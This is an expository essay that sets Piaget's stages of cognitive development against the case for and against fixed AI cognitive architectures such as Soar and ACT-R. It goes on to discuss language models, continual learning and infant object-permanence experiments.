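# Piaget's stages as a design principle for general AI, and the case against fixed cognitive architectures

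## Piaget's theory and the idea of a cognitive architecture

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) was a Swiss psychologist who held that intelligence grows through a fixed series of stages, each with its own way of thinking. In the first stage, an infant knows the world only by sensing it and moving in it. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treat this account as a design principle. In their view, a general AI, one that can handle the whole range of tasks people handle, has to grow up in a similar way. They doubt that a program can reach human-level thought if it is built on a cognitive architecture, a design that lays out the program's mental parts in advance.

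Piaget came to psychology from zoology, with a doctoral thesis on mollusks. In 1920 he took a post in Paris adapting English reasoning tests for French children. The psychologists Ginsburg and Opper recount in *Biography and Basic Ideas* (2016) that he soon found the wrong answers more interesting than the right ones. Children of about the same age made the same mistakes, and the typical mistakes changed with age. He concluded that older children think differently from younger ones and are not simply brighter.

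### The four stages

Ginsburg and Opper caution in *Infancy* (2016) that the ages given for Piaget's stages are rough estimates and vary between individuals and cultures.

The sensorimotor stage runs from birth to about age two. In its best-known test, an experimenter covers a toy with a cloth while a baby watches. At six months most babies don't try to find the toy, although they can pick up a cloth that interests them. Some months later they lift the cloth and take the toy. Piaget credited the older baby with the beginnings of object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when nobody can perceive it.

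In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, children talk, pretend and think about absent things, but they tend to judge by appearances. An experimenter fills two identical glasses to the same level, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter then pours the liquid from one into a taller, narrower glass. Children in this stage typically say the tall glass holds more. They lack conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes.

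Children come to understand conservation in the concrete operational stage, from about seven to eleven. For Piaget, an "operation" is an action that a person can perform and undo in the mind, as subtraction undoes addition. A child who can mentally pour the water back has no reason to believe the amount changed. Sorting tasks draw on the same ability. Given a box of wooden beads, mostly brown with a few white, a younger child can separate the colours but will say there are more brown beads than wooden ones. An older child can treat the brown beads as both brown and wooden, and compare the part with the whole.

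The formal operational stage begins at around eleven, when reasoning extends to what might be the case. In *The Psychology of Intelligence*, Piaget described its operations as working on propositions that the thinker merely supposes, as well as on real actions. A typical task is to find out whether the length of the string, the weight, the height of release or the force of the push makes a pendulum swing faster. Younger children tend to change several factors at once, while adolescents are more likely to test a hypothesis by varying one and holding the rest constant.

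Another conservation task shows why Piaget thought that children build such ideas for themselves. In *Piaget's Theory*, Piaget (1976) described asking children what happens to lumps of sugar in a glass of water. Before seven or eight, they suppose that the sugar is gone. At about that age, they believe it survives as invisible grains without weight or volume. At nine or ten, they think the grains have weight, and at eleven or twelve, they think the grains also take up room, so they expect the water to stay at its raised level after the sugar has dissolved. Because no child has seen the grains, Piaget inferred that experience alone could not have taught the idea, and that children had constructed it by mentally dividing a whole into parts and adding them back together.

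### Schemas and how they change

In Piaget's theory, the unit of cognitive growth is the schema (some translators write "scheme"), a repeatable pattern of action and knowledge. In one of his examples, the schema is whatever is common to every time a child pushes something with a stick or another tool. A newborn's schemas are reflexes such as sucking and grasping.

Assimilation means fitting an experience into an existing schema, as when a baby sucks a blanket. Accommodation means changing a schema that does not fit. A baby who sucks a thumb has assimilated the thumb to sucking, but the thumb calls for different mouth movements from the breast, and making them is an accommodation. Piaget wrote assimilation as a formula:

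(T + I) → AT + E

T is the existing structure and I is the new material it takes in. AT is the structure after it has absorbed that material, where A is a number greater than one that represents its gain in strength or scope. E is whatever the structure leaves out. If T is a baby's grasping and I is a new rattle, E might include the rattle's colour, which doesn't affect how the baby grasps it.

Assimilation and accommodation work in opposite directions. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (1955), Piaget described assimilation as conservative, since it makes the environment fit the organism as it already is, and accommodation as the source of change. Pretend play, in which pebbles serve as bread, results when assimilation dominates, and imitation results when accommodation does. Piaget reserved the word intelligence for activity in which the two are in balance, and he called the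 process that restores this balance equilibration. Each disturbance leads to a new balance, which ideally lets the organism cope with more of the world than the last one did.

*Suggestions for Genetic A. I* (Drescher, 1980) draws on Piaget's books to set out, in order, the steps by which an infant learns to grasp what she sees. At first, her looking and grasping schemas are unconnected. She follows a moving object with her eyes but does not reach for it, and she closes her hand on whatever touches her palm but does not look at it.

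Then her own hand passes in front of her face. She watches it as she would any moving thing, which is assimilation to looking. The hand drifts out of view, and over many attempts she adjusts her arm movements until she can bring it back and keep it there, which is accommodation. She begins to watch while she grasps and lets go, and later turns to look at things that touch her hand. Next she reaches for an object, though only when she can see the object and her hand together. She now treats what she sees as something to grasp. Her old movements often miss, and she corrects them little by little. Eventually she can reach for the object without seeing her hand. Looking and grasping have become parts of one larger schema, and the balance holds until she meets something the schema cannot handle, such as a toy behind a barrier. Drescher stressed that each new ability is only a slight improvement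 on earlier groping.

### Six sub-stages of infancy

Piaget divided the sensorimotor stage into six sub-stages, using notes that he and his wife made on their children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent. Much of the sequence consists of what he called circular reactions, actions that an infant repeats for their effects.

From birth to one month, the infant exercises and refines reflexes. On his second day, Laurent made sucking movements between meals with nothing touching his lips. By the twelfth day, when his cheek touched the breast, he searched for the nipple on the correct side, instead of on either side as before.

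Primary circular reactions appear between one and four months and centre on the infant's own body. Laurent's hand brushed his mouth by accident and he tried to suck it. At first he followed the hand with his mouth, but within days he was bringing the hand to his mouth, once thirteen times in a row.

In secondary circular reactions, between four and ten months, the baby tries to produce effects in the outside world. Piaget ran a string from Laurent's right hand to some rattling balls above the cot. A few days later, the right arm was swinging steadily while the left hardly moved. When Piaget moved the string to the left arm, the swinging switched too. This ruled out the possibility that the noise merely excited the baby into waving both arms. Laurent was only just past three months at the time, so the ages are approximate. Macmillan's textbook table *The Six Stages of Sensorimotor Intelligence*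 ends this sub-stage at eight months, while Ginsburg and Opper end it at ten.

From ten to twelve months infants combine two schemas, using one as the means and the other as the end. At six months Laurent had tried to get past his father's hand to reach a matchbox. At seven and a half months he hit the hand out of the way, using a blow he had practised on hanging toys, and took the box. Piaget considered this the first truly intentional kind of behaviour, because the infant has the goal in mind before finding the means. Object permanence is still incomplete. Piaget twice hid a toy parrot under a mattress on Jacqueline's left, and she found it both times. When he then moved it slowly, in full view, to a hiding place on her right, she turned and looked on the left. He took this as a sign that, for her, the parrot's place still depended on the action that had recovered it before.

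In tertiary circular reactions, from twelve to eighteen months, the child varies an action to see what will happen. Laurent, again younger than the usual age, dropped a toy swan and a box from different positions and watched how they fell. A child can also experiment this way to reach a goal. Drescher describes a child who tries to pull a long toy through the bars of a playpen and turns it many ways for a long while before getting it through. On later attempts, the child solves the problem faster.

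Mental representation appears in the last sub-stage, from eighteen months to two years. A child who has never used a stick to fetch something out of reach may now do so suddenly, with little trial and error, as though she had tried it out in her head. The harder version of the hidden-toy test also provides evidence of mental representation. The experimenter puts a toy in an open box, moves the box under a blanket, tips the toy out unseen and brings the box back empty. A younger child is surprised and gives up, but a child in the sixth sub-stage looks under the blanket, which requires her to picture a movement she did not see.

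Piaget's observations of infants covered only three children, and their parents were the only observers. But Ginsburg and Opper point out that independent investigators have generally replicated the observations, and that a parent can tell a baby who is unable to do something from one who is tired or bored. The description of the sequence of behaviours is therefore fairly secure, but this does not show that Piaget's explanation of it is correct.

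### What makes a stage

Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, lists the requirements for a stage in Piaget's sense. The order of the stages is fixed. A child may go through them quickly or slowly but cannot skip one, because each is a precondition of the next. Each stage differs in kind from its neighbours because it has its own mental structure, which should appear across many different tasks. Later stages incorporate the structures of earlier ones. Psychologists dispute whether real children fit this description.

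The structure that Piaget assigned to the sensorimotor stage gives an idea of what he meant. He borrowed it from geometry, where it is called a group of translations, and it consists of four rules about movements between places A, B, C and D:

- AB + BC = AC: two moves in a row amount to one longer move.
- AB + BA = 0: a move and its reverse lead back to the start.
- AB + 0 = AB: adding no movement changes nothing.
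- AC + CD = AB + BD: different routes can lead to the same place.

Piaget claimed that a toddler's behaviour comes to obey these rules, although no infant knows them as rules. She obeys them, for instance, when she takes a detour round an armchair or follows a ball through several hiding places. One structure would then explain successes that look unrelated. The same structure returns at a later stage, when the child has to rebuild in thought what she could already do physically.

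Piaget added that a definition of stages must leave room for construction. He rejected both the idea that the stages simply unfold from an inborn plan and the idea that the mind copies its structures from the world.

Piaget attributed changes in cognitive structures to "functional invariants", chiefly assimilation and accommodation, which work the same way at every age. A baby fits its thumb into its existing sucking pattern (assimilation) and adjusts the pattern to suit the thumb (accommodation). A physicist likewise fits measurements into a mathematical model and adjusts the model when an experiment contradicts it. Winstanley notes that distinguishing functions from structures also answers the common complaint that Piaget made development both gradual and abrupt, because the functions run continuously while the structures they produce differ in kind.

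Piaget's invariants appeal to people who hope to build a mind because a machine that had them might construct the rest of the mind itself. But Piaget described what the invariants do without explaining how they work. Drescher called Piaget's account a black-box sketch and set out to write a program that would supply the missing mechanism.

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that, instead of writing a program to simulate the adult mind, researchers might "try to produce one which simulates the child's." He thought a suitable education could then turn it into an adult mind. Johnston (2023), in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, counts Turing as a forerunner of constructivist AI, which is meant to start with little built-in knowledge and build its own concepts from experience.

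### Cognitive architectures

Researchers in a different tradition tried to specify the adult mind directly. A cognitive architecture is a design for the lasting structures of a mind, such as its memory systems and the cycle by which it decides what to do, and for how they work together. Many people who build these architectures also intend them as theories of human thinking. Two of the best known are ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed from his research on human memory, and Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. A programmer adds knowledge about a particular task to the architecture, much as one installs a program on a computer.

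Suppose that Soar controls a robot arm whose job is to clear a table, and that a cup is standing on a plate. One decision cycle goes like this:

1. Input. The robot's perception software places symbols in working memory, Soar's short-term store: the cup is on the plate, the plate is on the table, the gripper is empty.
2. Proposal. Soar compares working memory with its long-term rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, add this". All the rules that match take effect together. Some propose operators, Soar's term for possible actions, in this case "lift the cup" and "lift the plate". Others add preferences among the operators.
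3. Decision. A built-in procedure weighs the preferences and selects one operator.
4. Application. Further rules carry out the operator by changing working memory.
5. Output. Any command for the arm goes out, and the cycle begins again.

When the preferences do not decide between the two operators, Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse. It then treats the choice as a smaller problem and runs the same cycle on it. If it has rules about the effects of lifting, it can simulate both moves and find that lifting the plate first would topple the cup, which breaks the tie. A mechanism called chunking then stores a new rule, roughly "if a cup stands on a plate and both must go, prefer to lift the cup". The next time, the rule applies at once and no impasse occurs.

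Soar gains rules by chunking, can adjust the strength of its preferences according to reward, and adds to its long-term memories of facts and events with use. But experience does not change its set of memory systems, the order of its cycle, the kinds of impasse or the way chunking works. ACT-R is similar. It can acquire new rules and facts, and frequent use makes a memory easier to retrieve, but its modules and the cycle that connects them stay as Anderson's group designed them. Such architectures are fixed in this sense, and their critics call them "static".

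Piaget's theory also has a fixed part, the functional invariants, so both camps accept that something stays constant but disagree about how much. For Piaget, the child constructs the form of thinking itself, several times over, whereas Soar adds new rules to a framework that is complete from the start.

The robot's symbol for "cup" is linked to other symbols and to software that somebody else wrote, but only the programmer knows that it stands for cups. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. Piaget looked for the beginnings of meaning in action. At six months, Lucienne noticed two toy parrots hanging from a chandelier. She had sometimes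 had them in her cot, and now she shook her legs briefly without trying to reach the parrots. Ginsburg and Opper explain that Piaget took this shortened kick to be the parrots' meaning for her, as things to swing.

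## The argument against fixed architectures

Serov (2026), in *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, draws a conclusion about AI directly from Piaget's stages. Alexander Serov, who belongs to a Russian research group on automatic data acquisition, notes that more than 300 cognitive architectures already exist and doubts that designs of the usual kind can lead to human-level thought. In steps, the argument is this:

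1. Higher mental functions, such as abstract reasoning, form in natural stages, as Piaget's research showed.
2. Each stage ends in a qualitative change.
3. Designers of current architectures pick out the functions they consider essential to a finished mind, such as attention and planning, and reproduce them "mechanically".
4. A structure that stays the same cannot go through qualitative changes, so it cannot gain the functions that come from them.
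5. "Static" structures therefore have no prospect of reproducing higher mental functions.
6. The only way to general AI is to model how mental functions develop, beginning with the sensorimotor stage.

Serov leaves step 4 unstated, but the conclusion about "static" structures depends on it. The word "only" in step 6 is deliberate. *Kernel Based Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents* (Serov, 2022) had already called this "the only direction" that leads to true autonomous general AI.

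Serov, following Piaget, places the origin of symbols in infancy. A newborn agent would have reflexes but no inner picture of the world. By perceiving and acting, it would build one set of symbols for what it perceives and another for what it can do, and it would learn which actions serve which goals. An architecture modelled on an adult skips this period, so someone else has to choose its symbols.

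### Symbols chosen in advance

Serov argues that this choice limits what an agent can learn. The Soar robot that clears tables may break a cup, but its perception software has no symbol for a shard. Soar can combine the symbols it receives in any number of ways, but it cannot divide the scene more finely than those symbols do.

Neural networks that work on raw images have no such list of symbols, but Serov thinks their developers settle the meaning of the data when they choose it. A developer who wants a network to recognise a certain object collects photographs that contain it. This choice determines what the network will learn about, even if it finds the useful features without labels. Serov also rules out the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, wherever no basic set of symbols exists beforehand. On this view, the symbol grounding problem still has no general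 solution, and attempts at one usually fail because they rely on some ready-made meaning.

A preset alphabet restricts an agent more when its elements are larger. Symbols as large as "cup" restrict it a good deal, while letters hardly restrict it at all, since 26 of them are enough to write every book in English. Humans also have a preset alphabet at the level of the senses. Most people see colour with three types of receptor, and experience does not add a fourth. A language model's basic symbols are mostly words and pieces of words, but many models can fall back on single bytes, so they can take in any text.

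The point about photographs is weaker still. Parents choose much of what a baby sees, and nobody concludes that the baby's concepts belong to the parents. A narrow set of examples does limit what a learner can find out, but a wider set would fix that without requiring stages. Serov's objection is therefore strong against Soar's robot but fairly weak against a network that has learned from large and varied data.

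### Thórisson's case against building by hand

*From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I* (Thórisson, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion without arguing from children's stages. Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, says that his case need not depend on any particular theory of the mind. He criticizes the method he calls "constructionist" AI, in which engineers divide intelligence into parts, write the software for each part by hand and then try to join the parts together.

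He had done a lot of this himself. His examples include an architecture that let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children, and an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. Some of his group's systems had more than 80 modules. He also describes an annual contest in which a robot had to enter a conference building, find the desk, register, get to the lecture hall, give a two-minute talk about itself and take questions. Some entries involved several institutions and close to 20 researchers.

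Thórisson concluded from this experience that the method does not scale. Each module requires data in a particular format, so changing one can break others. Loosely connected modules interact in rare and complicated ways, and these interactions multiply as the system grows. The finished system tends to fail on input its designers did not anticipate. It may learn inside one module, as the radio host did, but it cannot reorganise the connections between modules, so learning never spreads through the whole system. His team had spent a decade on a better method for assembling such systems, and he judged the improvement linear at best. In *A New Constructivist AI*, Thórisson (2012) adds that no architecture had yet combined system-wide attention, system-wide learning and analogy-making.

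Thórisson's alternative is software that writes and organises most of itself. *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (Muehlhauser, 2014) describes one attempt, AERA, which extends its abilities by reconfiguring itself. His case for such systems rests on what he calls an operating assumption, that general intelligence is too complex for any ordinary software method to reach. His experience makes this plausible for systems made of hand-written modules. It is much less relevant to large neural networks, in which people write a fairly short program and training sets billions of numerical values.

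By 2017 Thórisson had extended the criticism to neural networks, arguing that they also get their meanings from a designer. His simplest example was a thermostat, whose designer decides that the input is temperature, which readings are possible and how the device should respond to them. An expert system for medical diagnosis is in the same position, since it relies on its users to enter only relevant symptoms. Thórisson thought that a neural network was only slightly better, because its developers still choose the inputs and the task. He also claimed that each network can learn only one task and that developers have to switch off its learning before they release it.

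### Brooks on dividing up a mind

In 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to dividing a mind into modules for perceiving, modelling, planning and acting. Modules need interfaces, which are formats for passing information between them, and Serov takes from Brooks the point that these formats impose restrictions unrelated to the robot's environment. The ICARUS architecture, for instance, has separate long-term memories for skills, goals and concepts, so anything a robot learns has to count as one of the three. Brooks divided his robots into layers by activity instead. One layer might avoid obstacles while another explores, each with its own path from sensors to motors, and some layers could suppress or inhibit others. But Brooks was objecting to where the boundaries lie, and his robots were as fixed as the architectures he criticised, because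 his team designed the layers by hand and they stayed as designed. Thórisson lists this method among those that remain tied to ordinary software practice.

### Four meanings of "static"

"Static" can refer to a system's modules, its basic symbols, its learning rule or what it has learned by the time of its release. Each of these can be static or not, regardless of the others, as a comparison of Soar with a large language model shows. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called "weights".

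| What may be fixed | Soar | A large language model | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules and their connections | Fixed | Layout fixed, but training determines what each part does | Serov, Thórisson; Brooks objects to the usual boundaries |
| Basic symbols | Fixed by the perception software | Fixed list of words and word pieces | Serov, Thórisson |
| Learning rule | Fixed | Fixed | Thórisson |
| Learned content after release | Keeps changing | Weights usually fixed | Serov, Thórisson |

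Objections to Soar often do not apply to language models, and vice versa, because the two systems are almost opposites. Soar keeps acquiring rules for as long as it runs, although its designers specified its parts in detail. Designers specify very little about how a language model should think, but its weights normally stop changing when it is released.

Thórisson's criticism is the broadest. He wants a system that improves its own methods of learning, which neither Soar nor an ordinary language model does. Serov's argument from stages is about modules, while most of the supporting detail is about symbols. The difference matters because an architecture could have fixed modules and still form its own symbols, or have changeable modules and symbols supplied by a programmer.

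### Does the conclusion follow from the stages?

Step 4 of Serov's argument does not account for Piaget's functional invariants, assimilation and accommodation. In Piaget's theory, these unchanging processes produce all the qualitative changes. A program with a fixed mechanism could also satisfy the theory, if the knowledge it builds can reorganise itself deeply enough.

Serov could answer that Soar fixes the wrong things. From its first cycle, Soar holds symbols in working memory and can use them to simulate a move before making it. In Piaget's account, infants take most of the sensorimotor stage to construct that ability. The complaint seems fair, but it concerns how much the designer builds in at the start, and it would apply equally to an architecture that began with the same symbols and then regularly rebuilt its modules.

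Both critics also keep something fixed in their own proposals. Serov's design starts with five components and a set of built-in reflexes, one of which turns the agent's attention to anything unexpected. Thórisson wrote in 2017 that when a system rewrites itself, some core principles need to be protected from change, since otherwise nobody could predict how it would develop.

Even if every child goes through Piaget's stages, which psychologists dispute, that would not show that intelligence can arise only this way. Children have short memories, weak muscles and growing brains, and these limits may largely explain the order in which they learn. A machine without these limits might learn in a different order or in no particular order.

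To rule this out, Serov would need a reason why the later abilities cannot exist without the earlier ones. Piaget offers the beginnings of one, since each stage incorporates the structures of the stage before. But even if reasoning about quantities requires the idea of undoing an action, a system may not have to discover that idea by moving things about. A designer might supply it, or the system might pick it up from text. It would take experiments to find out whether an idea acquired in that way works as well as one learned by moving things.

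The failure of roughly 300 architectures to match human thought is at most weak indirect evidence for Serov's argument, because the developmental approach had not succeeded either. In 2022 Serov wrote that constructivist AI had yet to answer its most important question, where an agent's first symbols come from.

### The case for a fixed architecture

Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, saw no conflict between a fixed architecture and flexible behaviour. Their model was the digital computer. Its processor fetches and carries out instructions one after another in the same way whether the computer is playing a game or keeping an inventory, because the differences in behaviour come from the programs in memory. A program can also write new programs, so the machine can gain abilities while the processor stays the same.

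They proposed that human flexibility has a similar source. A person's behavior depends mainly on their goals, the task and their knowledge. The architecture lets them use that knowledge, and its effects are visible mostly where it falls short, as in slips of the tongue, forgetting and delays in responding.

This is a good reply to the claim that a fixed structure can produce only fixed behaviour, but it doesn't show that Soar would develop as a child does. A computer that can run any program can run one that develops, but somebody or something has to find that program, and the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that Soar's learning would find it.

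Newell and colleagues were aware of the gap. They listed development among ten things that a human architecture must support, along with acting in real time, using language and living in a society. They also noted that a newborn seems to lack the very abilities it would need in order to acquire more, and took this as a hint that people have some special equipment for developing. They admitted that there was "little to say for now" about what an architecture should provide for this purpose.

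### A Soar model that learned conservation

Simon, Klahr and Newell (1992) describe Q-Soar, a program based on Soar, in *The Role of Measurement in the Construction of Conservation Knowledge*. They gave it the training that the psychologist Rochel Gelman had given to three- and four-year-olds in a 1982 study of number conservation.

Gelman's main group saw two rows of three or four objects. The children counted both rows and said whether the rows had the same number, before and after the experimenter spread out one row or pushed it together. A second group saw only one row and counted it once before and once after the change. A control group saw no changes. Afterwards, all the children answered conservation questions about larger rows.

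Q-Soar learned from small rows in this way:

1. It finds the number of objects in a row. Like a young child, it can do this at a glance for up to about four, an ability that psychologists call subitizing.
2. The experimenter spreads the row out.
3. Q-Soar finds the number again and compares it with the earlier one.
4. The difference is zero, so it concludes that spreading leaves number unchanged.
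5. Chunking, Soar's mechanism for storing the result of solving a problem, saves this conclusion as a rule about spreading.

The rule then applies to rows too large to take in at a glance. An untrained Q-Soar has no such rule and cannot measure a large row, so it relies on length and gets the answer wrong, as most of the control group did.

Simon and colleagues made two versions. Q-Soar-4, the model of a four-year-old, always checks the number of objects after a change. Q-Soar-3 treats a visible change to a row as a change in number, and checks only if something contradicts this. With a single row, nothing does, because the row just looks longer. With two rows, the lengths suggest that the numbers now differ, but a glance at the objects shows that they are still equal. This conflict causes Q-Soar-3 to check the number and learn.

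| | Trained on two rows | Trained on one row | Saw no changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds answering correctly | 71% | 9% | 6% |
| Q-Soar-3 | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Four-year-olds answering correctly | 70% | 46% | 15% |
| Q-Soar-4 | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |

The model reproduces the broad pattern, including a result Gelman had not expected. She thought one-row training would help nobody because it gives children no chance to match objects between rows, but it helped many of the four-year-olds.

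Q-Soar also offers a different explanation of the order in which children learn. Piaget held that a child must understand conservation before measurement makes sense to her. Simon and colleagues argue instead that children learn conservation by measuring, and that they learn it for number first because small collections are the easiest to measure. Water and string have no visible units to count, so conservation of continuous quantities comes a year or two later. If that is right, part of the sequence comes from the limits of young children's counting, and a machine that could measure liquids from the start would not need to follow it.

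As a reply to Serov, though, the model only partly succeeds. It acquired knowledge that Piaget treated as the mark of a new stage, with no change to its architecture. But the programmers wrote the difference between the two versions themselves, so Q-Soar doesn't show how a three-year-old turns into a four-year-old. Simon and colleagues could only presume that checking becomes automatic after enough conflicts. Q-Soar also learns all or nothing, whereas fewer than half of the four-year-olds benefited from one-row training. A Piagetian stage is supposed to appear across many tasks, but Q-Soar learns a rule about the number of objects in a row, and Simon and colleagues had not yet worked out how this might carry over to length or volume. The program also began with the procedures that the training required, so it provides no evidence about where symbols come from.

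### The standard model of the mind

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind" based on what three architectures, ACT-R, Soar and the newer Sigma, had in common. Its working memory is connected to perception, to movement and to separate long-term memories for facts and for skills. The model selects one action per cycle of roughly 50 milliseconds, and anything more complicated takes a series of cycles. Learning during ordinary activity can change anything in the long-term memories, but the modules and the cycle stay fixed.

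The agreement is less impressive because the three teams did not reach it separately. Rosenbloom helped to create Soar and later led the work on Sigma. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question whether this kind of convergence is good enough evidence, and also argue that the model has a glaring omission. Serov could also discount the agreement because all three architectures set out to explain how a working mind performs, so it is little evidence of how such a mind comes into being.

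### One task, and no learning after release

Two of Thórisson's claims from 2017 can be checked more directly. One is that a neural network can learn only one task, a common view that even defenders of fixed architectures shared. *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* (Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird, 2022) described the AI systems that produced fluent text and art as specialised for narrowly defined tasks.

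The claim that a neural network can do only the one task it was trained on is no longer tenable. A language model is formally trained on a single task, predicting the next piece of text, but the same weights can then translate, write software, summarise a contract and explain a proof. Even Serov, who is critical of the approach, accepts that language models automate many tasks. Thórisson had also said that a network would take at least as long to learn a second task as the first, because it could not draw on earlier experience, but broad training lets language models pick up many new tasks from a few examples.

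He also expected a program built for chess to stay limited to chess. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go with the same learning rule, although it needed a separately trained network for each game. A fixed learning rule can evidently work for more than the task its designers had in mind.

Thórisson's view of the field's direction has not changed. Computer Weekly reported his prediction that a new paradigm would replace artificial neural networks over the next three decades, and *The Future of AI Research* (Thórisson and Minsky, 2022) calls for a new kind of system.

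His other claim, that developers must stop a network's learning when they release it, has held up better. Companies still generally release language models with fixed weights and add to them by releasing a new version. Thórisson's reason was that a network that keeps learning will change in ways nobody can predict. Another difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many things in the same weights, so adjusting them to fit new material can damage what it learned earlier.

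Fixed weights don't prevent all learning. A model can read the manual for an unfamiliar program and then use the program correctly, but it loses what it read once the text is no longer in its input. Developers therefore let models save notes and look them up later. Like the facts that Soar adds to its long-term memory, these notes extend what the system knows without changing how it processes information.

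Other researchers are working on changing the weights themselves. In "Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then measured how much it had forgotten. When they adjusted all its weights, its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they adjusted only the memory slots that the new facts used heavily and earlier training had used little, the model learned the new facts equally well and its score fell by 11%.

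Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT went a step further the same year in Self-Adapting Language Models. Their model reads a passage, writes study material about it and then trains on that material. They rewarded it for writing material that led to better answers later. After this training, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It still forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

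Freezing therefore no longer looks necessary, though developers have good reasons to choose it. The MIT experiment is also relevant to Thórisson's more ambitious demand that a system improve how it learns. On a set of visual puzzles, the model chose some of the settings for its own training, such as how large each adjustment to its weights should be. Its designers still supplied the rule that turned those choices into new weights.

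## Whether children develop in stages

Serov treats Piaget's stages as settled science. Psychologists who repeat Piaget's tests generally get the same results, but they disagree about why the children fail. A child may lack an idea, as Piaget thought, or she may not yet be able to remember, plan or move well enough to use it. They also disagree about whether thinking changes across many tasks at once, as it should if Piaget's stages are real.

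### Looking time and hidden objects

Piaget concluded from the covered-toy test that, for babies under about nine months, a hidden toy no longer exists. But fetching a toy from under a cloth takes two actions in order, and Piaget himself observed that younger infants rarely combine actions like this. So a baby might know where the toy is but be unable to get it.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, described a test that requires infants only to look. An infant watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until she lost interest (habituation). The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the "possible" event, the rising screen hid the box, stopped when it reached the box and swung back. In the "impossible" event, the screen went through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were no longer there,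 then swung back to reveal the box unharmed.

The infants have already seen the screen make its full swing many times, so an infant who forgets the box should look longer at the possible event, where the shorter swing is new. An infant who expects the box to block the screen should look longer at the impossible event, where the screen makes the full swing. The 21 infants in the main experiment, aged about five and a half months, looked longer at the impossible event.

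In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) extended the test to younger babies. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

| Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box present (12) | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box (12) | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box present, quick to lose interest (9) | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box present, slow to lose interest (11) | 23.5 | 27.7 |

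The younger babies showed no effect as a group. Baillargeon separated those who habituated quickly from those who habituated slowly only after she had seen the data, but the same split appeared when she repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box. She concluded that at least some babies have object permanence by three and a half months, long before they can coordinate their actions, so that coordination cannot produce it. She left open whether the idea is innate or learned very quickly.

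Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a simpler explanation. Infants who have not finished taking in a sight often prefer to go on looking at it, and the impossible event contains the familiar movement. They wrote looking time as a sum. L is the infant's general level of looking, S the effect of a change in the screen's movement, B the effect of a change in whether the box is there, and P the effect of surprise at something impossible. For infants habituated to the full swing without a box:

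- Impossible event: L − S + B + P
- Possible event: L + S + B − P
- Difference: 2P − 2S

Either surprise (P above zero) or a preference for the familiar (S below zero) can produce a positive difference, so either could explain the 1985 result. To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of 12 infants to different displays and then tested every infant on four. Looking times depended on familiarity and novelty, not on whether the event was impossible. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen the first display fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement.

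Baillargeon's results for infants who saw no box count against this explanation. Without a box, neither swing is impossible, so the formula reduces the difference to −2S. These infants looked about equally at the two swings, so S was close to zero, and familiarity alone would not produce the 11-second gap in the group that saw the box. Bogartz and colleagues could reply that a new box makes the scene harder to take in and so revives the preference for the familiar. Groups of 12 infants are too small to settle which explanation is right.

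*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, and 62 of the studies found an effect in that direction. Some signs suggested that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.17 or 0.23. Infants who habituated quickly reacted more to new sights but no more to unexpected events, which suggests that the two reactions involve different processes. This finding also means that the split Baillargeon found among her youngest infants is not the usual pattern.

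The analysis makes it hard to dismiss the whole method as noise, but it combines expectations about objects with expectations about how people and other agents behave, and it includes neither drawbridge study. No large replication of the hidden-object experiments across many laboratories seems to exist. One would be valuable, because another well-known finding about infants did not replicate when tested that way. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories tested babies' reported preference for a character who helps another up a hill, and 49% of the 567 infants in the analysis chose the helper.

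Results from other measures are mixed. Perez and Feigenson (2022) found in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* that infants explored an object more after it had seemed to pass through a solid wall. Pupil size, which increases with surprise and mental effort, has provided weaker evidence. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020) found evidence in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* of memory for a hidden toy at 18 months but not at 10. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports an ambiguous result at nine to ten months.

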